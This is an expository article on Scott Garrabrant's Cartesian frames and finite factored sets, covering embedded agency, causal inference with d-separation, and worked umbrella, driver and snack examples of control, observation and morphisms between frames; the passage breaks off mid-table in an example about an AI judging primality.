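# Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

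## The questions behind the two formalisms

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are two formalisms for reasoning about agents, time and causation. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the first in 2020 and the second in 2021. MIRI is a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. A Cartesian frame presents an agent and its environment as one of many ways to divide up a set of possible worlds. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one way of writing it as a product. Garrabrant derives the order of variables in time, and which of them are independent, from this product alone, without a causal graph.

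Garrabrant wanted to drop two assumptions of the standard theories. Models of agency usually start with an agent, an environment, and fixed inputs and outputs between them. Causal inference usually starts with a list of variables. He already raised both objections in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the forum post that opened the 2020 work. He argued that the usual models treat agent and environment as primitives and divide the world into variables in only one way, with no means of moving to a different division or a coarser description.

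### An agent inside the world it reasons about

The first assumption suits a person playing a video game. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this player Alexei. He acts on the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not part of the game.

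AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the mathematical version of Alexei. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits the history so far, and weights each program that computes one by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

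Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. She is too small to store even one complete hypothesis about the world, so the usual account of learning, in which a reasoner starts with a full set of hypotheses and eliminates those that observation contradicts, does not apply to her. Demski and Garrabrant group her difficulties under decision theory, models of a world larger than the modeller, trust in a more intelligent successor, and conflict among an agent's own subsystems.

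The decision-theoretic difficulty arises even in a choice that should be trivial. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to work out that it will take the ten. To compare the options, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the five. This is P(outcome and five) / P(five), which is undefined because both probabilities are 0.

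An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Suppose it takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it would take the five. The statement would then be true, with its second half trivially true because the agent never takes the ten. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of P would make P true, we can prove P. So a proof of the statement exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five.

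The boundary between agent and world is just as unclear. If two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, Emmy might control one or both, depending on where one draws the boundary around her. Garrabrant notes in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that even a single speaker's output could be taken to be either the movement of the mouth or the words.

His answer was to ask which facts about the world an agent can force to be true or false, rather than treating outputs as given. A Cartesian frame has just enough structure for that question: a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. Inputs, outputs and time are then derived, and Garrabrant hoped that the derived versions would depend less on exactly where one draws the boundary. He acknowledges that this approach makes the agent's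 freedom to choose among its options the most basic ingredient of the theory, so frames do not explain what it means for Emmy to choose at all.

Work on the dualistic side of the problem continues. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to formalize the failures commonly ascribed to AIXI as a model of embedded agency and to prove that they occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

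### Worlds, variables and products

Both formalisms start from a set of possible worlds, W. A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail. For example, if we describe a garden in the early morning only by whether it rained overnight and whether the sprinkler ran, there are four possible worlds. If we also recorded how many millimetres of rain fell, there would be many more.

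A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. "Did it rain?" splits the four garden worlds into two groups of two, while "Did the garden get any water?" splits them into a group of three and a group of one. Any question with exactly one answer in each world produces a partition, so a partition can serve as a variable, with its parts as the variable's values. Four worlds allow fifteen partitions and therefore fifteen variables, most of which people would not normally name.

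The Cartesian product of two sets is the set of all pairs with one member from each. The product of {rain, no rain} and {on, off} consists of the four garden worlds. Daniel Filan gave the plane as an example in his 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. The x coordinate divides the plane into vertical lines and the y coordinate divides it into horizontal ones, and each vertical line meets each horizontal line in exactly one point. Finite factored sets reverse this process, in that one starts with a bare set and asks in which ways it is a product.

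Two variables X and Y are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged: P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) for all their values. If it rains on half of all nights, and a timer that ignores the weather runs the sprinkler on half of all nights, then each garden world has probability 1/4 and the two variables are independent. X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if the same holds once Z is known: P(x, y | z) = P(x | z)P(y | z).

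### Reading independence off a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causal inference on these graphs. Two small cases cover most of the theory needed here.

The first is the chain rain → wet ground → slippery ground. Suppose the ground is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise, and that wet ground is slippery with probability 0.8 and dry ground with probability 0.1. Then the ground is slippery with probability 0.73 after rain and 0.17 otherwise, so rain and slipperiness are dependent. But given that the ground is wet, the probability that it is slippery is 0.8 whether or not it rained. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant pictures this as blocking a path, where conditioning on something along the path stops information from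 getting across.

Conditioning on a collider, a variable where two arrows meet, has the opposite effect and can make two independent causes dependent. Take rain → wet ground ← sprinkler, and suppose that rain and sprinkler are independent, each with probability 1/2, and that either one is enough to wet the ground. If the ground is wet, three of the four equally likely worlds remain, and rain has probability 2/3. The probability of rain drops to 1/2 if we also learn that the sprinkler ran, and rises to 1 if we learn that it did not.

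The rule of d-separation extends these cases to graphs of any size. A path between two variables is blocked if it passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or through a collider when neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. According to a classical theorem, a graph d-separates X and Y given Z exactly when X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) set out to generalise this theorem in *Factored space models*.

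The word "every" matters because a single distribution can contain extra independences by accident. Suppose rain leaves the ground wet three times in four. The sprinkler never runs on rainy nights, but on dry nights it runs three times in four and always wets the ground. Rain affects the ground both directly and through the sprinkler, but the ground is wet with probability 3/4 whether or not it rains, so rain and wet ground are independent in the data. A slight change to the sprinkler's timer would make them dependent again. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph, which rules out such coincidences. The converse, that every d-separation corresponds to an independence, is the Markov condition.

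With both conditions, one can sometimes infer temporal order from statistics. The two ends of a chain are dependent until one learns the middle variable, and the same is true of a reversed chain or a common cause. Only a collider has the opposite pattern. If rain and sprinkler are independent overall but dependent given wet ground, and there are no hidden common causes, the arrows must point into the wet ground, so the rain and the sprinkler came first. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of his 2021 talk, Garrabrant ranks Pearl's approach as the most important advance in the understanding of time since Einstein.

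### Who drew up the list of variables?

In the same talk he accuses Pearl of cheating a little. Pearl's method begins with a collection of variables and their joint distribution. Discussion tends to focus on the distribution, but the collection of variables is information too. *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary*, a second version of the talk, gives the plainest example, in which five yes-or-no variables describe 32 possible worlds. Someone given only the 32 worlds, without labels, would know much less. Garrabrant (2021) writes in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may go on to reason from the wrong variables.

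The wrong list of variables can create dependences that a better list would remove. In the interview, Garrabrant describes an object that carries a number, zero or one, and is either blue or green. The object is "grue" if it is a green zero or a blue one. Suppose the colour is independent of the number and blue has probability 0.8. Then a zero is grue with probability 0.2 and a one with probability 0.8. An analyst who recorded number and grueness would see a strong dependence and look for its cause, while an analyst who recorded number and colour would see no dependence.

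One could try to avoid choosing variables by using all of them, meaning every partition of the set of worlds. Garrabrant objects that many of these variables are deterministic functions of others, and the part of Pearl's theory he wants to imitate has no good way to infer the time order of such variables, at least without data from interventions. The number of variables, about 10^26 for 32 worlds, does not trouble him.

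How much this matters depends on the use. An epidemiologist with columns of measurements has reasonable grounds for the list, and Garrabrant concedes that Pearl's method, with its extra assumptions, can sometimes establish an order in time that his own cannot. The assumption is harder to defend when the raw data are the pixels of an image and the causes are the positions of objects, which are unknown functions of the pixels. Garrabrant also objects on philosophical grounds, and tentatively calls this objection his true crux. He holds that nothing about a variable is real beyond its information content, so if X′ is an exact copy of X, it makes no sense to ask whether Y depends on X or on X′.

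The two assumptions are closely related. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, "agent" and "environment" are themselves features into which one might divide the world, so fixing the boundary between them in advance also fixes part of the list of features.

### Motive and chronology

Garrabrant opened his 2021 talk by explaining that he wants to reduce existential risk, which for him means working out how to align advanced AI. He tries to do this by becoming less confused about intelligence, optimization and agency, and the mathematics is a by-product. He told Filan that he goes back and forth on whether it is useful. It might be, because he finds that more practical questions run into the same obstacles. For example, one AI safety proposal is to build a system that optimizes only locally and does not look far ahead, but when Garrabrant tries to say what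 that means, he wants a better account of the boundary between agent and environment. He also speculates that researchers who treat the individual neurons of a neural network as its basic variables may be working with something like grue.

Demski and Garrabrant's survey was first released in 2018, according to MIRI's web page about it, *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant began posting the Cartesian frames sequence in late October 2020, and in MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) he described it as "applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's". He had finished it by the end of November, according to MIRI's *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020). But he was dissatisfied because frames assumed that the choices of agent and environment form a product, and he wanted to know what made something a product. That question led to finite factored sets, which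 he presented in the talk of May 2021. In September 2021 Garrabrant (2021) announced papers on both formalisms. The one on factored sets is nearly identical to his forum sequence, while Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild rewrote the frames material for philosophers as *Cartesian Frames* (2021). In December 2024 Garrabrant, Magdalena Wache and four co-authors published the paper on factored space models, which recasts factored sets as an alternative to causal graphs for modelling probability distributions.

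## Carrying an umbrella when it may rain: what an agent controls and observes

A woman looks out of the window, sees whether it is raining, and decides about her umbrella. Both the weather and the umbrella can vary, so there are four possible worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). Because she has seen the weather, she has four options. She can always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only in rain, or carry it only in sun. Each option combined with each state of the weather gives exactly one world:

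| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | us |
| never carry | nr | ns |
| carry only in rain | ur | ns |
| carry only in sun | nr | us |

This matrix is a Cartesian frame. A Cartesian frame over a set W of worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of states of the environment, and · is a function from A × E to W, called the evaluation function. We write a · e for the world that results from option a and state e. In the matrix, the rows are options, the columns are states, and the cells contain worlds. The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix, which here is all four. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces. Garrabrant gave them a new name because he interprets them as agents and environments, which leads him to different mathematical questions.

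An option can be a whole policy, such as "carry only in rain", rather than a single movement at one moment. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the elements of A as possible ways the agent can choose to be. It suggests several readings of E, including the agent's uncertainty about how the world depends on the agent's behaviour. Neither set has built-in times, sensors or limbs.

### Ensuring and preventing

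A property of the world, such as "she has an umbrella", corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, here {ur, us}. An agent can ensure a set S if one of its options leads into S whatever the environment does. It can prevent S if one of its options leads outside S whatever the environment does. A set is controllable if the agent can do both:

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a ∈ A has a · e ∈ S for every e ∈ E}
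- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : some a ∈ A has a · e ∉ S for every e ∈ E}
- Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

She can ensure S if every entry in some row of the matrix is in S. The four rows are {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}. She can ensure each of these and any set that contains one of them, since ensuring "umbrella" also ensures "umbrella or sunshine". The nine sets she can ensure are therefore these four pairs, all four sets of three worlds, and W. She can prevent a set exactly when she can ensure its complement, so the preventable sets are the same four pairs, the four single worlds and the empty set.

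The sets on both lists are the four pairs with exactly one world from each column. So she controls whether she has an umbrella. She also controls whether she has it exactly when it rains, because the set of worlds where that holds, {ur, ns}, is one of the four. She can neither ensure nor prevent the other two pairs, "rain" {ur, nr} and "sun" {us, ns}.

The framework does not make any of her four options more basic than the others, and Garrabrant counts this as part of its point. We can start with carrying and not carrying, and build the other two options from them as policies. We can also start with "match the rain" and "match the sun". Always carrying is then the conditional policy of matching the rain when it rains and the sun when it shines.

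### Observing without a sensor

The frame contains nothing like an eye or a window, so Garrabrant defines observation through choice. Take a set S and two options a₀ and a₁. An option a implements the policy "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁" when the following holds for every e: if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, and if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e. Write if(S, a₀, a₁) for the set of options that do this. The agent observes S if it has such an option for every pair:

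Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : for all a₀, a₁ ∈ A, the set if(S, a₀, a₁) is non-empty}

Suppose a₀ is "always carry" and a₁ is "never carry". To observe rain, the agent needs an option that matches a₀ if it rains and a₁ otherwise. That option gives ur in the first column and ns in the second, which is the third row of the matrix. Every other pair works too, because the four rows cover every way of choosing umbrella or no umbrella for each kind of weather. She therefore observes rain, and swapping a₀ and a₁ shows that she also observes sun. Every agent observes the empty set and W, since the required option is a₁ for the empty set and a₀ for W.

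She does not observe whether she has an umbrella. If a₀ is "never carry" and a₁ is "always carry", the policy would have to leave the umbrella if she carries it and carry it if she leaves it, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction rules out every other set that contains one world of a column but not the other. Her observable sets are therefore the empty set, rain, sun and W.

If we delete the two conditional options and keep only "always carry" and "never carry", she still controls whether she has an umbrella, but nothing else. Rain is no longer observable, because we deleted the row for the policy "if it rains, always carry, otherwise never carry". Only the empty set and W remain observable. The worlds and the weather are unchanged, and we removed no sensor. The smaller matrix fits both a woman who has not looked out of the window and one who has looked but promised yesterday to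 ignore what she sees.

Rohin Shah, who summarized the 2020 posts for the Alignment Newsletter, calls this a "very black-or-white criterion", because one missing policy is enough to break it. If we delete only "carry only in sun" from the original four policies, she can still take the umbrella exactly when it rains, which is all most people want from looking out of the window. But rain is no longer observable, because she cannot do the reverse.

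An agent that gains options can lose observable sets as well as gain them. A woman whose only option is to carry the umbrella observes all sixteen sets of worlds, because any policy for choosing among her options always selects that one. If she also has the option "never carry", she observes only two sets. With all four options she observes four. However, an agent never loses a controllable set by gaining options or by facing fewer states of the environment.

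If an agent observes S and T, it also observes their complements, their union and their intersection. For the union, some option a₂ implements "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁", and some option a₃ implements "if T then a₀, otherwise a₂". Option a₃ agrees with a₀ whenever S or T holds and with a₁ otherwise. Garrabrant points out that the usual models separate an agent's immediate sensory data from other things it might know, whereas observables already include whatever follows logically from them.

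### Why no set is both controllable and observable

No set appears on both of the woman's lists, and the same is true of every frame whose environment is non-empty. Garrabrant derives this in the slides of his October 2020 talk, *Cartesian Frames*, from the lemma that if S is observable, every column of the matrix lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

To prove the lemma, suppose S is observable but some column e is mixed, so that a₀ · e is outside S and a₁ · e is inside it. Since S is observable, some option a implements "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁". If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no column can be mixed when S is observable.

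The theorem follows from the lemma. If S is controllable, one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside it, so every column is mixed. If there is at least one column, then by the lemma S is not observable. The requirement of at least one column is necessary because, if an agent has at least one option and there are no columns, every statement about "every e" is trivially true, and every set is both controllable and observable.

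Shah likens the contradiction in the lemma to the sentence "this sentence is false". Adding rows cannot fix a mixed column. The woman with two options, by contrast, has columns that are unmixed with respect to rain and lacks only the right rows. So a fact is observable only if the environment settles it without the agent's help, and the agent must also have the right rows.

If an agent can ensure S, which is a weaker kind of control, and also observes S, then S was inevitable. Some row lies inside S, so every column has at least one cell in S, and by the lemma every column lies entirely in S. In the umbrella frame, the only set the agent can both ensure and observe is W.

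Garrabrant sees the theorem as a first hint of time, because what an agent can observe must in some sense come before what it controls. He makes this precise in the last of the 2020 posts.

### Bystanders and meteors

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* contains several variants of the example, which differ a good deal in how many sets the agent controls and observes:

| Variant | Options | States of the environment | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
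|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has not seen the weather | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| She has seen the weather | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| She has seen the weather, but a meteor may strike | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Bystander: the environment settles weather and umbrella | 1 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| She settles weather and umbrella | 4 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

In the last two rows, the powerless agent observes everything and the all-powerful agent observes nothing, the reverse of what one would expect. Garrabrant explains that in a theory about choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. A bystander with one option trivially conditions on everything, while an agent that settles every fact can't condition on any of them, because it could always act to make that fact false. This is consistent, but it differs somewhat from the ordinary meaning of "observe", since the bystander doesn't need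 to perceive anything.

In the meteor variant, a third column stands for a meteor that hits the Earth before the woman is born, and all four of her options lead to the same new world, m. Every set she can ensure contains m and every set she can prevent lacks it, so she can't both ensure and prevent any set, which means she controls nothing. She can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning that she carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. She also "observes" the meteor, although she does not exist in the world where it strikes, because her options do not differ there and any of them satisfies whatever a policy prescribes for that world.

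Garrabrant mentions two ways to avoid the loss of control. One is to count ensurable sets as the agent's outputs. The other is to assume that there is no meteor, which removes the third column and restores the four controllable sets. The problem arises because the definitions require success in every column, however improbable, and a frame has no probabilities. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) leaves adding probabilities over environments to future work.

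*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends the matrix to many agents, with one dimension for each. Alongside ensuring, preventing and controlling, it defines a graded notion of control called "manageability", in which an agent can ensure a property with a certain degree of confidence, provided that the other agents behave in particular ways. If we treated the meteor similarly, carrying the umbrella would presumably still be manageable for the woman despite a one-in-a-million chance of a strike.

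### Where do the options come from?

All these results depend on which rows the matrix has, and the definition of a frame includes no rule for choosing them. It assumes an agent that can choose freely. If physics is deterministic, the state of the world an hour ago already determines both the weather and whether the agent carries the umbrella. Anyone who knew that state completely would write a matrix with one row, one column and one world, say ur. Its agent would control nothing and observe everything, like the bystander, and the same would be true of a stone by the door.

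Shah accepts that one cannot apply frames directly to deterministic physical laws. In his view, they model what agency looks like from the inside. The woman at the door does not yet know what she will do, and the rows are the options she is considering. If we treat part of the world as able to make choices, a frame is a suitable way to describe its perspective.

*Cartesian Frames* takes the agent's set of options as given, as decision theorists usually do when they ask which act is best. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", and the agent's free choice in a frame fits that definition well.

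In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant pictures the real world as one enormous static object. Someone who looks at it at different levels of detail will sometimes find what looks like a local function, where the state of one thing determines the state of another no matter what the rest of the world is like. Choice has this form, since each option yields a definite result. Garrabrant would like to treat choice as a special case of the world's general structure, perhaps one that depends on what we lump together or split apart, but the definition of a frame does not explain how to do so.

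I think the appeal to an inside view is a good answer for someone who already has the list of options and wants to know what follows from it. It helps much less when the list is in dispute. For example, if the woman is sleepwalking past the umbrella stand, people may disagree about whether she has the option of taking the umbrella. They will then write down different matrices and get different controllable sets, and none of the theorems can settle the disagreement.

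The definitions also don't test whether something is an agent. Shah deliberately illustrates them with the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets may or may not melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if exactly one does, and cool if neither does. By trapping sunlight, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral, and by not trapping it, the atmosphere can prevent a hot world. It controls nothing, because no set of these three outcomes is both ensurable and preventable. Shah says that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, and he warns readers not to expect a result that would find agents inside a neural network.

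### The matrix in game theory

A Cartesian frame closely resembles the normal form of a two-player game, in which the rows are one player's strategies, the columns are the other's, and each cell holds a pair of payoffs. Applying two utility functions to the world in each cell, one for the agent and one for the environment, turns a frame into such a game, although Garrabrant finds it a bit weird to give the environment a utility function. Without utilities, the theory covers only what an agent could do, not what it does or should do.

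It matters that the cells hold worlds and not payoffs. In Garrabrant's example, the ultimatum game, one player offers the other 6 or 3 out of 12 units and keeps the rest, but if the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. The second player has four strategies: accept either offer, accept only 6, accept only 3, or reject both. If each cell records the offer and the reply, we get the umbrella matrix with the offer in place of the weather and acceptance in place of the umbrella, so the second player observes the offer.

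But suppose each cell records only the payoffs. A rejected 6 and a rejected 3 then become the same world, (0, 0), which appears in both columns. By the lemma, an observable set must contain both columns if it contains (0, 0) and exclude both if it doesn't. The second player therefore observes only the empty set and W, even though the rules of the game are unchanged.

Garrabrant describes much of his project as an attempt to infer a game's extensive form from its normal form. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows then. Converting the tree into the normal form, a matrix, is routine. He wants to know how much of the tree one can recover from the matrix after erasing its row and column labels, and he compares this with how Pearl infers a causal diagram from a joint probability distribution.

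The matrix is just as familiar in decision theory, and *Cartesian Frames* introduces frames through Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put money in an opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box and leave a second one. The rows are "take one box" and "take both", and the columns are "money in the opaque box" and "no money". The matrix contains all four cells but doesn't represent the predictor's skill, which makes two of them very unlikely.

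### Hutter's agent with its channels given

Garrabrant calls the model behind Hutter's AIXI the cybernetic agent model. To describe the woman with the umbrella in this model, a modeller would declare in advance an input with two values, rain and sun, and an output with two values, carry and leave. Her policies are the 2² = 4 functions from inputs to outputs, which are the four rows of the matrix.

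Garrabrant works in the opposite direction. He starts with four rows and the worlds they lead to, and derives the two-valued input from them as the observable sets. This is also why deleting two rows had such a drastic effect. If we forbade an agent like AIXI to use some of its policies, it would still receive observations through its input channel, but a frame has no channel apart from the options. For the same reason, the matrix doesn't show how she learns of the weather, and the frame is the same whether she looks out of a window or a neighbour phones her.

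Garrabrant intends frames to supersede the cybernetic model and to handle edge cases better. The definitions above do not yet do so in one ordinary case. Suppose the woman has not looked outside but has heard a forecast that is right nine days in ten. There are now four columns, one for each combination of weather and forecast, and her choice can depend only on the forecast. No row has her carrying the umbrella in both rain columns and leaving it in both sun columns, so rain is not observable. If the worlds also record the forecast, she observes the forecast, but rain is still unobservable, just as it would be if she had heard no forecast.

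*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* keeps the boundary between agent and environment as a starting assumption. It extends partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step with incomplete information about a hidden state. The paper separates the components of an agent that depend on the consequences of its actions from those that depend on the agent's own structure, and compares the safety properties of agents that reason in these different ways. A frame can't represent this distinction, because it has rows but doesn't describe how the agent picks one.

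## Choosing a road at two levels of detail: when two frames describe the same situation

Two people can describe the same situation with different matrices. One may list more options, split a state of the environment in two, or record less in each cell. To compare such frames we need maps between them, which the 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* introduces with the example of a driver. She chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and later gets a third option when a new country road is added.

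To have some numbers to work with, suppose the seaside road always takes 60 minutes, while the highway takes 40 in light traffic and 90 in heavy traffic. A world records the road and the minutes, so h40 means "highway, 40 minutes". Before the country road opens, the frame C is:

| | light | heavy |
|---|---|---|
| seaside | s60 | s60 |
| highway | h40 | h90 |

Suppose the country road takes 50 minutes when it is dry and 80 when it is flooded. The later frame D then needs four states:

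| | light, dry | light, flooded | heavy, dry | heavy, flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | s60 | s60 | s60 | s60 |
| highway | h40 | h40 | h90 | h90 |
| country | c50 | c80 | c50 | c80 |

### Fitting the old driver into the new road network

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g : A → B and h : F → E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a ∈ A and f ∈ F.

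This equation is the adjointness condition. Playing option a against the translated state h(f) in the old frame must produce the same world as playing the translated option g(a) against f in the new frame.

For the driver, let g send each old road to itself, and let h send each new state to the old state that leaves out whether the country road is flooded. There are two old options and four new states, so there are eight equations to check. For the seaside road, both sides of all four equations are s60. For the highway, h sends the first two columns of D to "light", where the entry in C is h40, and the last two to "heavy", where it is h90. The highway row of D has the same entries, so (g, h) is a morphism. There is no morphism from D to C, because the country road leads to c50 or c80 and neither world appears in C.

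The function on environments runs backward because the driver has to cope with every state of the new environment. Suppose we add a fifth column to D for a landslide that turns the seaside trip into a detour of 180 minutes. The driver is then no longer guaranteed a 60-minute trip. A forward map from old states to new ones could still send "light" to "light, dry" and "heavy" to "heavy, dry", and every equation would hold because neither old state maps to the landslide. The backward map has to assign an old state to the landslide too. No old state puts s180 in the seaside row, and no other row of the new matrix is s60 throughout, so there is no morphism.

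A morphism therefore preserves guarantees. If some row a of C lies inside a set S of worlds, then row g(a) of D also lies inside S, because each of its cells equals some cell of row a. So D's agent can ensure or control anything that C's agent can. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a post from his 2020 sequence, Garrabrant reads a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, since it can copy any strategy of C's agent. He also reads it as an interface that lets us combine the options of C with the states of D, filling in the cells with either side of the adjointness equation. For the driver this gives two rows and four columns, which describe someone who has not heard of the country road but drives in a region that has one.

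"Stronger" covers two advantages, having more options and having fewer states to worry about. Garrabrant's example is a student deciding whether to study for a test. Yesterday she could still have planned to cheat, so she had one more option (row). If she learned that her teacher was a demanding marker, she would have fewer states (columns) to worry about. These two versions of her are each at least as strong as the student today, but there is no morphism between them in either direction.

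Two frames can differ even if there are morphisms between them in both directions. For example, suppose the outcome in one frame is w₁ if the agent and environment both agree to a handshake, and w₀ otherwise. A smaller frame has one option for the agent, one state for the environment, and the single outcome w₀. The larger frame is at least as strong as the smaller one because its agent can decline the handshake. The smaller frame is at least as strong as the larger one because it amounts to the larger frame plus a promise that the environment will decline. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for telling whether a morphism exists between two frames. He conjectures that the problem may be NP-complete, and nobody has found a fast general algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

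### Exchanging the driver and the traffic

The dual of a frame C is its transpose C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e. Rows become columns, and the agent and environment swap roles. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D* to C*, so the environment map h now runs forward and the option map g runs backward.

In the dual of the driver's frame, the traffic has the options "light" and "heavy", and the driver's choice of road is the state of the environment. The traffic controls nothing, because both of its rows contain s60. The seaside road limits the traffic in the same way that the meteor limited the woman with the umbrella.

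Garrabrant admits that swapping agent and environment may be philosophically odd. The driver's options are possible in the sense that she could choose them, but light traffic may be possible only in the sense that she does not know whether traffic is light. If so, transposing the matrix exchanges choice with uncertainty. The mathematics is still symmetrical, so any theorem about agents gives a corresponding theorem about environments.

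### Duplicate rows and columns

Suppose another modeller adds detail by splitting "heavy traffic" into traffic caused by roadworks and traffic caused by a football match, and "take the seaside road" into taking it while humming and in silence. The worlds still include only the road taken and the travel time in minutes. The matrix grows from two rows and two columns to three of each, but the extra row and column are exact copies of existing ones.

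To form the biextensional collapse of a frame, we keep one copy of each distinct row and column. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses differ at most in the names of the options and states. The fastidious modeller's frame is equivalent to C, but the two handshake frames are not equivalent to each other, because only one of them contains w₁.

Equivalence can also be defined using only morphisms. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, Garrabrant's list of the main definitions in the sequence, calls two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) between the same frames homotopic if (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. Two frames are equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions such that each round trip is homotopic to the identity, the morphism that changes nothing. A round trip from the fastidious modeller's frame to C and back may replace humming with silence and still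 be homotopic to the identity, because the two rows have the same world in every column. A round trip that replaced the seaside road with the highway would not be homotopic to the identity.

Garrabrant treats frames that are equivalent in this sense as the same because he takes the worlds more seriously than the lists of options and states. If humming makes no difference to any world, there is no reason to count it as a separate option at this level of detail. Adding or deleting copies never changes what an agent can ensure, control or observe. Ignoring copies is also practical, because many constructions on frames produce them, and equations between frames that ought to hold would fail if we counted them.

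### When only enjoyment counts

Equivalence cannot remove a distinction between worlds. If the description of a world includes whether the driver hummed, the two seaside rows differ, and we have to change the set of worlds to make them equal.

Let p : W → V be a function from a detailed set of worlds onto a coarser one. The functor p° sends the frame (A, E, ·) over W to the frame (A, E, ⋆) over V, where a ⋆ e = p(a · e). This keeps the rows and columns and applies p to each cell. The functor also sends each morphism (g, h) to the same pair of functions. The pair is still a morphism because the two sides of the adjointness equation are the same world in W, so they remain equal after we apply p.

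*Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a choice of snack, where four environments reduce to two once only enjoyment counts. To fill in the details, say the snacks are biscuits and crisps, the person craves something sweet or something salty, and the packets are red or blue. If a world records the snack, the packet and the enjoyment, all four columns are different. If we then keep only the enjoyment, we get:

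| | sweet, red | sweet, blue | salty, red | salty, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biscuits | enjoyed | enjoyed | not enjoyed | not enjoyed |
| crisps | not enjoyed | not enjoyed | enjoyed | enjoyed |

The colour of the packet no longer matters, and the collapse has one column for each craving. So frames that are not equivalent in a detailed description can become equivalent in a coarse one, but equivalent frames never stop being equivalent when the description is made coarser.

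Coarsening can also create new morphisms. Suppose the driver's worlds record only whether she arrives within the hour. Then there is a morphism from D to C as well as the one from C to D. The new morphism sends the country road to the highway, "light" to "light, dry", and "heavy" to "heavy, flooded". The world c50 had no counterpart in C, but it now becomes "on time", which C contains.

Control is the same at both levels for any set that both descriptions can express. Let S be a set of detailed worlds and T a set of coarse ones, such that w is in S exactly when p(w) is in T. A row lies inside S exactly when the corresponding coarse row lies inside T, so the agent controls S exactly when it controls T. The driver can ensure that she is on time by taking the seaside road, but neither of her original options makes her late in all traffic, so she does not control her punctuality at either level.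 She does control which road she takes, but no set of coarse worlds corresponds to this.

### Observing more by describing less

Observability carries over in one direction only. If S is observable in the detailed frame, then T is observable in the coarse one, because the option that implemented a conditional policy still does so after we apply p. The converse fails, as Garrabrant shows in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* with an AI that has to say whether a number is prime. It becomes hot if it computes the answer or deliberately wastes energy, and stays cool otherwise:

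| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| compute, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
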